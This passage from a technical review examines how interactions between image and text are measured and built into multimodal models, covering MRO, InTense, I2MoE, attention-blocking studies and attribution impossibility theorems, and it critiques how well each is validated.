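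It is less clear that redundancy caused the improvements. Ryan and colleagues captioned a quarter or half of all the training examples rather than using PID to select them, because the estimator needs a fixed list of answers and the training data included open-ended tasks. The estimator also measures redundancy imperfectly. On the Hateful Memes validation set, adding random letters to the text raised estimated redundancy by 42%, about as much as adding captions from a small model (40%). Captions from a larger model raised it by 109%.

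Captioning can also reduce synergy. In UR-FUNNY, a humor dataset, estimated redundancy stayed at zero after captioning, while synergy fell by 30% and unique text information rose more than eightfold. Ryan and colleagues therefore leave high-synergy examples uncaptioned when they can estimate synergy. In a separate experiment on hateful memes, a model's stability under corrupted inputs generally improved as they captioned more of the training data, but collapsed at the 100% setting. They conclude that a model needs training examples with varied interactions.

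## Can a model be built so that its contributions separate by design?

EMAP, DIME and InterSHAP all start from a trained model. A model can instead be built from separate parts whose outputs are added together, such as one network that receives only the image, one that receives only the text and one that receives both. But the network that receives both can learn everything the other two could, and its output would then count as "interaction" even where it depends on only one modality.

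### Training the interaction on what is left over

Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Additive Fusion*, prevent this with a method called Multimodal Residual Optimization (MRO). Let ŷ_uni be the sum of the image network's and the text network's outputs, ŷ_int the output of the network with both inputs, and y the correct answer. Training minimizes

L(y, ŷ_uni) + L(y, [ŷ_uni] + ŷ_int)

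Here L measures the prediction error, and the square brackets mean that training treats ŷ_uni as a fixed number in the second term. The first term trains the unimodal networks to predict as well as they can by themselves. The second trains the interaction network to correct their remaining errors without influencing the unimodal networks. With three modalities, another network learns to correct the errors that remain after the single-modality and pairwise networks.

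Suppose the correct outputs are the four logits from the earlier example with two questions and two photographs: 4, 0, 1 and 1. If all four pairs are equally common and L is the squared error, the unimodal networks together learn 3, 1, 2 and 0, and the interaction network learns 1, −1, −1 and 1, the same split as EMAP's. If we trained only the sum of all the parts, the interaction network could produce all four logits by itself with the same error.

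MRO and EMAP can give different results when some pairs are more common than others. EMAP finds the additive function closest to a trained model over all pairings, while MRO fits its additive part to the correct answers on the pairs that occur in the data. With squared error, MRO would therefore learn the same split as generalized functional ANOVA. The published models used absolute error and cross-entropy, so they match that split only approximately.

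MRO separates the contributions in a single run of the model. Wörtwein and colleagues used a three-modality version of EMAP, which needs far more runs, only to check the result. On synthetic sums and products, the interaction networks contained almost no unimodal contribution. On five datasets of emotion and sentiment in video and one of Instagram posts, MRO separated the parts significantly better than training all the parts together did.

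Separating the contributions did not reduce performance. MRO had an average score of 0.599 over ten tasks, compared with 0.588 for a single fusion network. The average combines correlations, accuracy and AUC. Without its interaction networks, MRO scored 0.587, so its additive part did about as well as the single fusion network.

Wörtwein and colleagues also tested whether MRO finds interactions where people do. They asked 40 crowd workers to rate the emotion in 100 clips from the transcript, the muted video, muffled audio, or everything together. A weighted sum of the three single-modality ratings explained 85% of the variation in the full ratings. MRO's interaction tended to be larger on clips where this sum fitted poorly for ratings of how pleasant the emotion was, but the correlation was only 0.20 (p = 0.043). The correlation was not significant for ratings of the emotion's intensity.

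### A relevance score for every product

*Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) presents InTense, a method that scores each modality and each combination of modalities separately. One network per modality produces a vector, and InTense multiplies every component of one vector by every component of another. A linear last layer then combines the original vectors with these products. The relevance score for a modality or combination is based on the size of the layer's weights on the corresponding vector or block of products.

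In early tests, the scores for products were much too high, even when the data contained no interactions. If the text network produces (1, u) and the image network produces (1, v), their products include u × 1 and 1 × v, so the product block can represent the purely additive function 3u + 4v. This can even lower the training penalty. If the penalty sums the Euclidean norm of each block's weights, it is 3 + 4 = 7 for separate text and image blocks but √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one product block.

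InTense fixes this by subtracting each component's average before multiplying, so that no component can stay at a constant value such as 1. It then centers the products and rescales each block to the same average size. Subtracting the averages before multiplying also makes the product block a pure interaction in EMAP's sense, apart from a constant, because a text component multiplied by an image component that averages zero gives a product that averages zero over all images.

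Centering is not enough for three modalities. If two components are always equal and randomly either 1 or −1, their product is always 1, so the product of all three equals the third component. InTense therefore also subtracts from the product of all three each component multiplied by the average product of the other two.

In a synthetic test, the label was the exclusive-or of two modalities, and a third modality was irrelevant. InTense gave a high score only to the product of the first two, while an older method, Multimodal Routing, favored the product of all three. The table gives accuracy in percent on real data, and the additive version in it has no products.

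| Dataset | MRO | Additive version | InTense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 66.5 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| UR-FUNNY (humor) | 63.4 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| MOSI (sentiment) | 75.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| ENRICO (interface designs) | 49.2 | 47.1 | 50.8 |
| AV-MNIST (digits) | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |

Products improved accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points on five of the six datasets. InTense came within about two points of a multimodal transformer, an ordinary fusion network without relevance scores.

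### Experts for unique, redundant and synergistic information

Other designs define their parts using partial information decomposition instead of the additive split. They use a mixture of experts, a model that combines the outputs of several networks (the experts) using weights that depend on the input. *MMoE* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) sorted training examples by whether predictions from the image alone and the text alone were correct. It counted an example as redundant if both predictions were right, unique if only one was, and synergistic if neither was, and trained a separate expert on each group.

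Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, train all the experts together, without sorting the data. Every expert receives both modalities. During training, the method also replaces the image or the text vector with random noise and compares each expert's new output with its original one. An extra loss rewards the following behavior:

| Expert | Image replaced | Text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to image | Output changes | Output stays the same |
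| Unique to text | Output stays the same | Output changes |
| Redundant | Output stays the same | Output stays the same |
| Synergistic | Output changes | Output changes |

Another network calculates a weight for each expert from the two inputs, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. The weights and outputs serve as the explanation. For the film *Shrek*, the image expert and the redundancy expert both supported the genre "animation" and received the higher weights, while the synergy expert counted against it. Fifteen people judged the weights for 20 films each, and 70% of their ratings were positive. These ratings show that the weights looked plausible but don't establish that they described the model correctly.

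Xin and colleagues compared I2MoE with the multimodal transformer on which they built its experts:

| Dataset | Transformer | I2MoE |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI (Alzheimer's disease), accuracy | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| MIMIC-IV (one-year mortality), accuracy | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| MM-IMDb (film genres), micro F1 | 59.7 | 61.0 |
| MOSI (sentiment), accuracy | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| ENRICO (interface designs), accuracy | 47.4 | 48.2 |

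On MOSI, a simpler fusion method reached 76.6%, well above both. I2MoE also has four to six times as many parameters as the transformer, but size does not explain the gain on ADNI. In the ablations in *I2MoE*, a version with the same experts but without the extra loss reached only 58.7% accuracy on ADNI. On ENRICO, removing the loss lowered accuracy by just 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

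### Masking pairs of words and patches

I2MoE compresses each modality into one vector, so its experts cannot show which word or image region mattered. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) give the experts a separate vector for every word and image patch. The method then finds the most important words and patches for each expert and scores pairs of them. For the synergy expert, the score estimates the Shapley interaction index. For the redundancy expert, a pair scores highly if one member alone has a large positive effect and adding the other changes little.

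To test the scores, they took pairs from the top 10% of features in each modality, masked the highest-scoring 5% of these pairs, and compared the result with masking random pairs from the same pool. ENRICO's two modalities are both images, a screenshot and a wireframe. MMHS150K contains tweets with images, which the model classifies as hateful or not. The table gives micro F1 for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the others, in percent:

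| Pairs masked | MM-IMDb | ENRICO | MMHS150K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 54.8 | 70.0 |
| Random, synergy expert | 57.0 | 51.4 | 68.0 |
| Top-ranked, synergy expert | 56.0 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Random, redundancy expert | 61.4 | 52.4 | 68.4 |
| Top-ranked, redundancy expert | 59.3 | 51.7 | 67.5 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that masking top-ranked pairs consistently lowers performance more, but it made no difference for synergy on MMHS150K. Most of the other gaps are one or two points and come from one trained model per dataset. Masking a pair also removes each part's separate effect, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily come from their interaction. Comparing the drop from masking the pair with the drops from masking each part alone would test for interaction more directly.

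This version scored 67.9 on MM-IMDb, where the original I2MoE scored 60.3, and 51.3% on ENRICO, where the original scored 45.4%. The new version also uses stronger pretrained encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping words and patches separate. Kim and colleagues compare the new version's explanations with those of an ordinary transformer with the same encoders, but they don't report that transformer's accuracy.

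### Does an expert labeled "synergy" carry synergy?

The losses do not guarantee that the contributions separate. For example, a synergy expert could choose between "yes" and "no" by the sign of a score. A real image and a real text each add 1 to the score, while noise in place of either subtracts 3. The score is then 2 for every real pair and −2 when one input is noise. Replacing either input with noise reverses the output, which gives the lowest possible synergy loss. Yet the expert is additive, and its output is the same for every real example, so it provides no information about the answer.

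The other labels have similar problems. An expert that ignores both inputs satisfies the redundancy loss perfectly. One that uses only the text can satisfy the loss for unique text information even if the image contains the same information. Xin and colleagues argue that their losses approximate the parts of PID, but their argument is about losses that compare the experts' outputs with the correct answer. The extra losses they use in training compare an expert's outputs only with each other.

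Sorting examples by unimodal predictions, as in MMoE, doesn't identify synergy reliably either. Suppose the image scores answers A, B and C at 5, 0 and 4, and the text scores them at 0, 5 and 4. The image alone favors A and the text alone favors B, but the sums are 5, 5 and 8, so an additive model chooses C. If C is correct, MMoE would label the example synergistic, although solving it requires no cross-modal interaction.

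I2MoE's weights can also create interactions outside the synergy expert. If the text expert outputs 2 for one question and 0 for another, and its weight is 0.9 with one photograph and 0.1 with another, it contributes 1.8 and 0.2 for the first question and 0 for the second with either photograph. The mixed difference of these four contributions is 1.6, even though the expert itself uses only the text.

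Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* They trained the feature-level model on synthetic data whose label required an interaction such as exclusive-or. The synergy expert received an average weight of only 16%, compared with 25% under an equal split among the four experts. An expert with a low weight can still contribute a lot if its outputs are large, but someone reading the weights as an explanation would conclude that synergy mattered least.

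Kim and colleagues then added a penalty for similarity between the experts' internal vectors. The synergy expert's weight rose to 27%, still barely more than an equal share. The weight on the correct expert also rose for the other kinds of data, from 22–31% to 33–42%.

Their ablation on ENRICO tested whether the features highlighted in an explanation affect the prediction. Each score is how much more the model's output drops when the highlighted features are masked than when random ones are.

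| Role losses | Similarity penalty | Micro F1 | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52.1 | 16.5 |
| Yes | No | 52.7 | 13.2 |
| No | Yes | 52.1 | 17.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1 | 29.1 |

The role losses alone did not make the explanations more faithful. Combining them with the similarity penalty gave a much higher score, but the results varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.4. The penalty also raised the score of an ordinary mixture of experts without assigned roles, from 20.2 to 29.0, so a faithful explanation is not evidence that the experts' labels are correct.

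A component that can represent interactions may still contribute few of them. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, one model was designed to multiply features from its two inputs, but its measured interaction was still low. *MSCR* (2026) introduces a training method meant to increase synergy and checks the result independently with InterSHAP. In all three settings, the measured share of interaction was larger than in models with the same architecture but different training. A similar measurement of I2MoE's synergy expert would be better evidence of what it contributes than its label.

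### Other designs and larger models

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes MultiModN, a model that processes modalities one after another and can skip any of them. A user can therefore see the prediction from each modality alone without replacing the others with blank or noisy inputs. However, the change in the prediction at each step depends on the order of the modalities, because it includes the new modality's interactions with the earlier ones.

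*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* divides each modality's internal vector into components for unique, shared and synergistic information. The synergy component receives both the products of two vectors and the vectors themselves, so it can also learn an additive function. On UR-FUNNY, with video and text, the method reached 65.5%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary joint training.

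Recent work applies expert designs to more kinds of data. *IMEX-FND* (2026) uses five experts to detect fake news from text and images. One of them handles information "unique" to a stream that already combines the two. In *Massively Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), Han, Liang and colleagues first estimate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy between data streams, then use the estimates to decide which expert processes each piece of input. Their design doesn't need a new expert for every modality, which matters for medical data with dozens of sensors.

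Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs at the scale of current general-purpose models. The largest version of I2MoE in its efficiency comparison has 6.7 million parameters. MMoE came closest, with experts based on ALBEF, BLIP2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that received image captions instead of images. It raised Qwen2's F1 score on MUStARD by 7 points but slightly lowered its accuracy on UR-FUNNY. Yu and colleagues found that stronger models generally gained less.

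At larger scales, a related approach separates the training data instead of the model. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes MINT, which groups instruction datasets by type of interaction and fine-tunes a multimodal language model separately on each group. This improved results considerably over training on all the data together, but it doesn't divide an individual answer into contributions.

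Compute is one obstacle to scaling up I2MoE, because it needs a separate fusion network for each expert. On MM-IMDb, training took 44 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary transformer. In a model like LLaVA, the language model combines the image and the text, so a direct equivalent of I2MoE with four experts would need four language models.

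## Do the decompositions describe how models really fuse their inputs?

A decomposition can correctly describe the function from a model's inputs to its outputs without correctly describing how the network computes it, because different networks can compute the same function in different ways.

The earlier logits for "glass" show why. Suppose a network's text encoder outputs s = 1 for the question about the table's material and s = −1 for the question about what is on it. Its image encoder outputs p = 1 for the glass table and p = −1 for the wooden one. The network's last step computes

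1.5 + 0.5s + p + sp

which gives the logits 4, 0, 1 and 1. A second network mixes words and image patches in its first layer and arrives at the same four logits. EMAP gives both networks the same split. If they also agree on masked inputs, so do InterSHAP and every other score that uses only outputs. Yet one network fuses its inputs at the very end and the other at the very beginning.

### Pairs that never occur

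Even as descriptions of the function, these scores rely on inputs that a model seldom or never met in training, such as mismatched pairs, blank images and noise. Two models can agree on all real data and still have different interactions. In this example, t1 occurs only with v1, and t2 only with v2:

| Model | (t1, v1), real | (t2, v2), real | (t1, v2), mismatched | (t2, v1), mismatched | Interaction at (t1, v1) |
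|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Model B is additive and model A isn't, but they differ only on the mismatched pairs, so you can't tell them apart by testing them on the real pairs.

The choice of replacement for a missing input also matters. LXMERT, for example, had an accuracy of 27% with a random question and 8% with no question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) compared two baselines for Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The results were used to predict how small changes to an input would affect a model. A baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, and both were often close to random guessing. The data had only one modality, but the problem also applies to multimodal models. Without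 detailed knowledge of the model, nobody can tell in advance which baseline is right.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that some failures don't depend on the baseline. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME does not.

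The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some baseline inputs lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is varied enough to combine any behavior within that range with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

Suppose an image patch has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1. Model A outputs 2 for any brightness between 0.5 and 0.7. Model B's output rises from 1 to 3 over the same range and is 2 at 0.6. Both models output 1 at the baseline, so the patch has an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1 in both, and we can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly brighter patch would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviors near the input, there are two models that have those behaviors but the same attributions. In the worst case, a test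 that uses only the attributions is no better than guessing, because its detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about the larger regions that DIME and MM-SHAP use.

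The theorem does not apply directly to interaction scores, because all of its counterexamples are sums of one-feature functions, for which a correct interaction score is zero. But a similar argument limits what these scores can show. With a single baseline, the interaction between an image and a text depends on only four of the model's outputs. Two models can agree on those four and differ on every other input, so a score that is correct for the four inputs does not show how the model behaves on even a slightly altered image.

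Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. For example, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that react to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply with the input. Many questions about fusion need far fewer runs. For instance, one can check whether a model would still answer "glass" for a wooden table by showing it a wooden table.

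Other theorems concern features that carry the same information, as a photograph and a detailed caption do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally accurate models recognize a dog, one from the photograph and the other from the caption. A faithful ranking puts the image first for one model and the text first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. Leaving the two unranked would make the ranking stable but incomplete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can avoid the problem.

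### Missing data

Information scores for a dataset can be misleading because curators often discard examples that lack one modality. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *ICYM2I* with two random bits and a label that is their exclusive-or. They removed the second bit and the label from half of 10,000 examples, with a probability that depended on the first bit. Among the remaining complete examples, one value of the first bit was four times as common as the other.

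In those examples, the second bit alone predicts the label 80% of the time, and the exact synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.72. Choi and colleagues estimated the synergy at 0.99 bits from the full data and 0.62 from the complete examples. The rule behind the label is the same in both cases, and only the frequencies differ.

Their correction weights each complete example by the inverse of its chance of being complete. An example with a 20% chance counts five times, and one with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. This brought the estimated synergy back to 0.96 bits. The correction works only if the observed variables explain which examples are incomplete, which can't be confirmed from the data.

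Choi and colleagues then applied the method to the diagnosis of structural heart disease from electrocardiograms and chest X-rays. Only 12,587 of 98,397 patients had an X-ray. The correction reduced the share of information unique to the X-ray from about 5% to 1.8%. The corrected parts add up to 0.57 bits, out of only about 0.73 bits of uncertainty in the diagnosis. A model with that much information should predict almost perfectly, but theirs had an AUC of 83%. The corrected amounts are therefore probably too high, which makes the 1.8% uncertain too.

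### Tracing the image through the network

To find out where fusion happens, researchers have to change something inside the model. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this in four LLaVA models by blocking attention, the only means by which one position in the sequence can receive information from another. They blocked one route at a time in nine neighboring layers and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They used six kinds of question from GQA, with an average of 920 examples each, and analyzed only those that the model had answered correctly. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers:

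| Blocked route | Where blocking mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four kinds of question, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for a question about an object's attribute |
| Image directly to last position | Nowhere in particular | Almost none for most questions |

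Image information evidently reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer, mostly through the question's positions. When Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the image separately, the first fall came mainly from blocking patches that didn't contain the objects in the question, and the second mainly from blocking patches that did. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the picture to the question, then details of the relevant objects.

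Zhang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the jump in synergy that Xiu and colleagues found at the last layer. When Zhang and colleagues read out a prediction from every layer, the correct answer appeared about halfway through the network as "wood", and later layers moved the probability to "Wood". A researcher who looked only for the capitalized word would therefore think the answer appeared much later than it did. Synergy measured from the answer's final form could appear late for the same reason.

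Blocking a route shows that information passed along it, but not that the model combined the information interactively. Suppose a model gives the logits 4, 0, 1 and 1 from the earlier example. If the blocked route carried only the interaction, the logits would become 3, 1, 2 and 0, as in EMAP's projection. If it carried everything from the image, both photographs would give the same logits, perhaps 2 for the first question and 1 for the second. Either way, the logit for the first question and the glass table falls from 4, to 3 or 2. Zhang and colleagues measured only such falls. Their finding that the relevant objects matter separately suggests an interaction, but a stronger test would keep the image the same and change which object the question is about.

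The closest comparison between an internal intervention and a decomposition comes from Wu and colleagues' blocking experiment on LLaVA-1.6, which used the same six kinds of question as Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues blocked the route from image to question in just nine layers, which greatly reduced the answer's probability, with similar results for all four models. Wu and colleagues blocked it in every layer, but their score for the information unique to the question positions hardly fell. This score evidently doesn't track how strongly the model supports its answer.

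Another problem is that, for the one kind of question with only "yes" and "no" as answers, Wu and colleagues' four parts add up to 13.6 bits, although such an answer can carry at most one bit. The blocking experiment can still show changes in the model's internal vectors, but it doesn't validate the decomposition as a measure of information about the answer.

### Different circuits for the same task

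In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B) solve the same five tasks from an image and from text. In one task, for example, a model had to count the bananas in a picture, or the word "banana" in a list.

For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. They ranked the components by an estimate of how much the logits would change if each one behaved as it does for a prompt with a different answer. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved over 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity of all the others. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

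Nikankin and colleagues found that the text and image circuits had little in common. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, the circuits scored about 0 at the positions of the image or list, 0.12 at the question and 0.38 at the last position. But exchanging the parts of the two circuits that process the question changed performance little, as did exchanging the parts at the last position. Exchanging the parts that process the image or list lowered performance to the level of random components.

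So different components in the same model can do equivalent work on the same question, which a score based on outputs can't reveal. The experiment doesn't measure fusion itself, though, because it compares images with text versions of the same content and doesn't separate an image's additive effect from its interaction with the question.

The vectors for an image gradually became more similar to those for the matching text, which suggests that the image became easier to combine with text. Most of this change happened in later layers, after the question's positions had already taken in much of the information. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied image vectors from later layers into earlier ones. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap to the text tasks. They tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which may exaggerate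 the gain. The same procedure helped less on text in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain on images.

Nikankin and colleagues' results fit with Zhang and colleagues' finding that visual information enters the question's positions in the lower and middle layers. But neither study calculated an additive projection or an interaction index for its models, so they can't show whether a model with a larger interaction score also moves more information between image and text.

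### A large interaction without binding

CLIP gives true image-caption pairs higher scores than mismatched ones, which requires a cross-modal interaction. But it can do this without registering which words in the caption belong together. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested it on pictures of two objects. For an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and "a blue square and an orange triangle". It did little better than chance across these tests.

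They then tested whether the information was missing from CLIP's vectors or whether CLIP failed to use it. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to read its color or other attribute from the image vector, and another to read it from the text vector. The test set contained only combinations of object and attribute that the classifiers had not seen in training. The table gives accuracy in percent on three synthetic datasets:

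| Dataset | CLIP chooses the right caption | Attribute read from image vector | Attribute read from text vector | Right caption after linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |
| Chance | 50 | 12 or 25 | 12 or 25 | 50 |

The correction in the last column multiplies the text vector by a learned matrix before CLIP compares it with the image vector. Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on correct and swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. The large improvement is the best evidence that the encoders already captured the information and that CLIP's comparison of the two vectors did not use it.

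The classifiers alone are weaker evidence of binding, because high accuracy on this test doesn't require much of it, especially for text. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to list the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. The classifiers still reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors, far above chance. They scored higher on CLIP's own vectors.

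A visual search test supports the conclusion for images. A classifier using CLIP's image vectors had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone was enough to identify it. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 80% for up to 35 objects. When CLIP compared the images with captions, accuracy remained at chance.

The linear correction helped on real photographs too. On ARO, a benchmark of captions with swapped words, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. The correction slightly lowered accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects.

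The reference distribution determines whether an interaction score can reveal CLIP's weakness. Suppose a model scores a pair by counting the colors and shapes that the image and caption share. One photograph shows an orange square and a blue triangle, and the other a red circle and a green star. Each gets 4 with its own caption and 0 with the other's, so the interaction for a true pair is (4 − 0 − 0 + 4)/4 = 2. If the second photograph instead shows a blue square and an orange triangle, with a caption to match, all four pairs get 4 and the interaction is zero. Randomly chosen photographs would therefore make this model look good at combining image and text, while photographs that differ only in which attributes go with which objects would reveal that it ignores those pairings.

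Moeller and colleagues' maps have the same limitation. They show that CLIP often links the word "cat" to the cat in an image, but a model can do that without linking "black" to a black cat and "white" to the white dog beside it.

### Human judgments

Human judgments are one possible independent standard for these scores. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of collecting such judgments, using 50 examples from each of five datasets and 12 annotators in four groups of three. One group directly rated redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each modality on a scale from 0 to 5. Another group labeled the examples from one modality or from both. The other two groups labeled each example from one modality, then saw the other and could change their answer.

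The direct ratings for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR averaged 4.97 and 4.76 for synergy and zero for the other three interaction types. Sentiment, humor and sarcasm had more mixed profiles. Annotator agreement on the four ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators using similar ratings in the original PID study by Liang and colleagues reached 0.68 to 0.72.

Agreement within datasets was much worse. For all three video datasets, it was slightly below zero for both language-unique information and synergy. The annotators agreed that questions about pictures need both modalities more than sentiment does, but they didn't agree on which video clips need both. Even for pictures, one annotator reportedly treated the answers as unique to the image, because the question only determines what to look for. This report is hard to reconcile with published averages of zero for unique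 information, but it shows how differently people can understand the categories.

Liang and colleagues also used PID to convert the annotators' labels into the same four parts. Synergy was again the largest for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR. For sentiment, one kind of label gave redundancy as the largest part, and the other gave information unique to language. So the agreement between people's ratings and PID is uneven, and the close match on VQA 2.0 may be partly an artifact. Too few examples can create spurious synergy, as with the earlier estimates for this dataset. There were at most 150 sets of answers, and one estimate adds up to 6.8 bits, close to the maximum of 7.2 bits for 150 different answers.

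The automatic method in this study analyzes people's labels, not a model. Even perfect agreement would show only that the scores match what people need to solve a task, while a model might solve the same task through a shortcut.

### What a convincing validation would need

Tests with a known answer avoid this problem, but only if they check the right property. DIME's synthetic test checks whether a method separates sums from products, and Hasić and colleagues' digit test checks whether it identifies the modality a model uses. A method can pass Amit and colleagues' tests, however, without detecting any interaction. They counted about 50% for each input as correct for both a sum and a product, and also checked that the share shifted when one input had 10 or 100 times the weight of the other.

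A better benchmark would include pairs of models that a method must tell apart. To test scores based on outputs, it could pair an additive model with an interactive one that has the same Shapley values. To test methods that examine a model's internals, it could pair networks that compute the same function but fuse their inputs in different layers. The benchmark's creators would need to build the fusion into the networks by hand, because a trained network may solve the task in a way they didn't intend.

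For real models, researchers should repeat the measurement with several reference distributions: random images, images that suit the question, and pairs that differ in only one detail. If the interaction changes sign or the ranking of models changes, a single figure is misleading. The scores should also predict the model's outputs for pairs that were not used to calculate them. Repeating the calculation would show how much of a score is noise, and applying the method to an untrained network would show how much follows from the method's definition.

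The remaining step is to combine the two kinds of evidence in one experiment. Suppose a map shows an interaction between the word "table" and the table in a photograph. A researcher could run the model on all four pairings of two questions and two photographs, then repeat them with attention blocked between that word and the patches showing the table, for only eight runs in total. If the map describes the model's internal process, this should shrink the mixed difference more than blocking the same number of other patches does. A small change wouldn't refute the map by itself, because image information can also reach the answer through other words. The researcher would then have to block those routes too.
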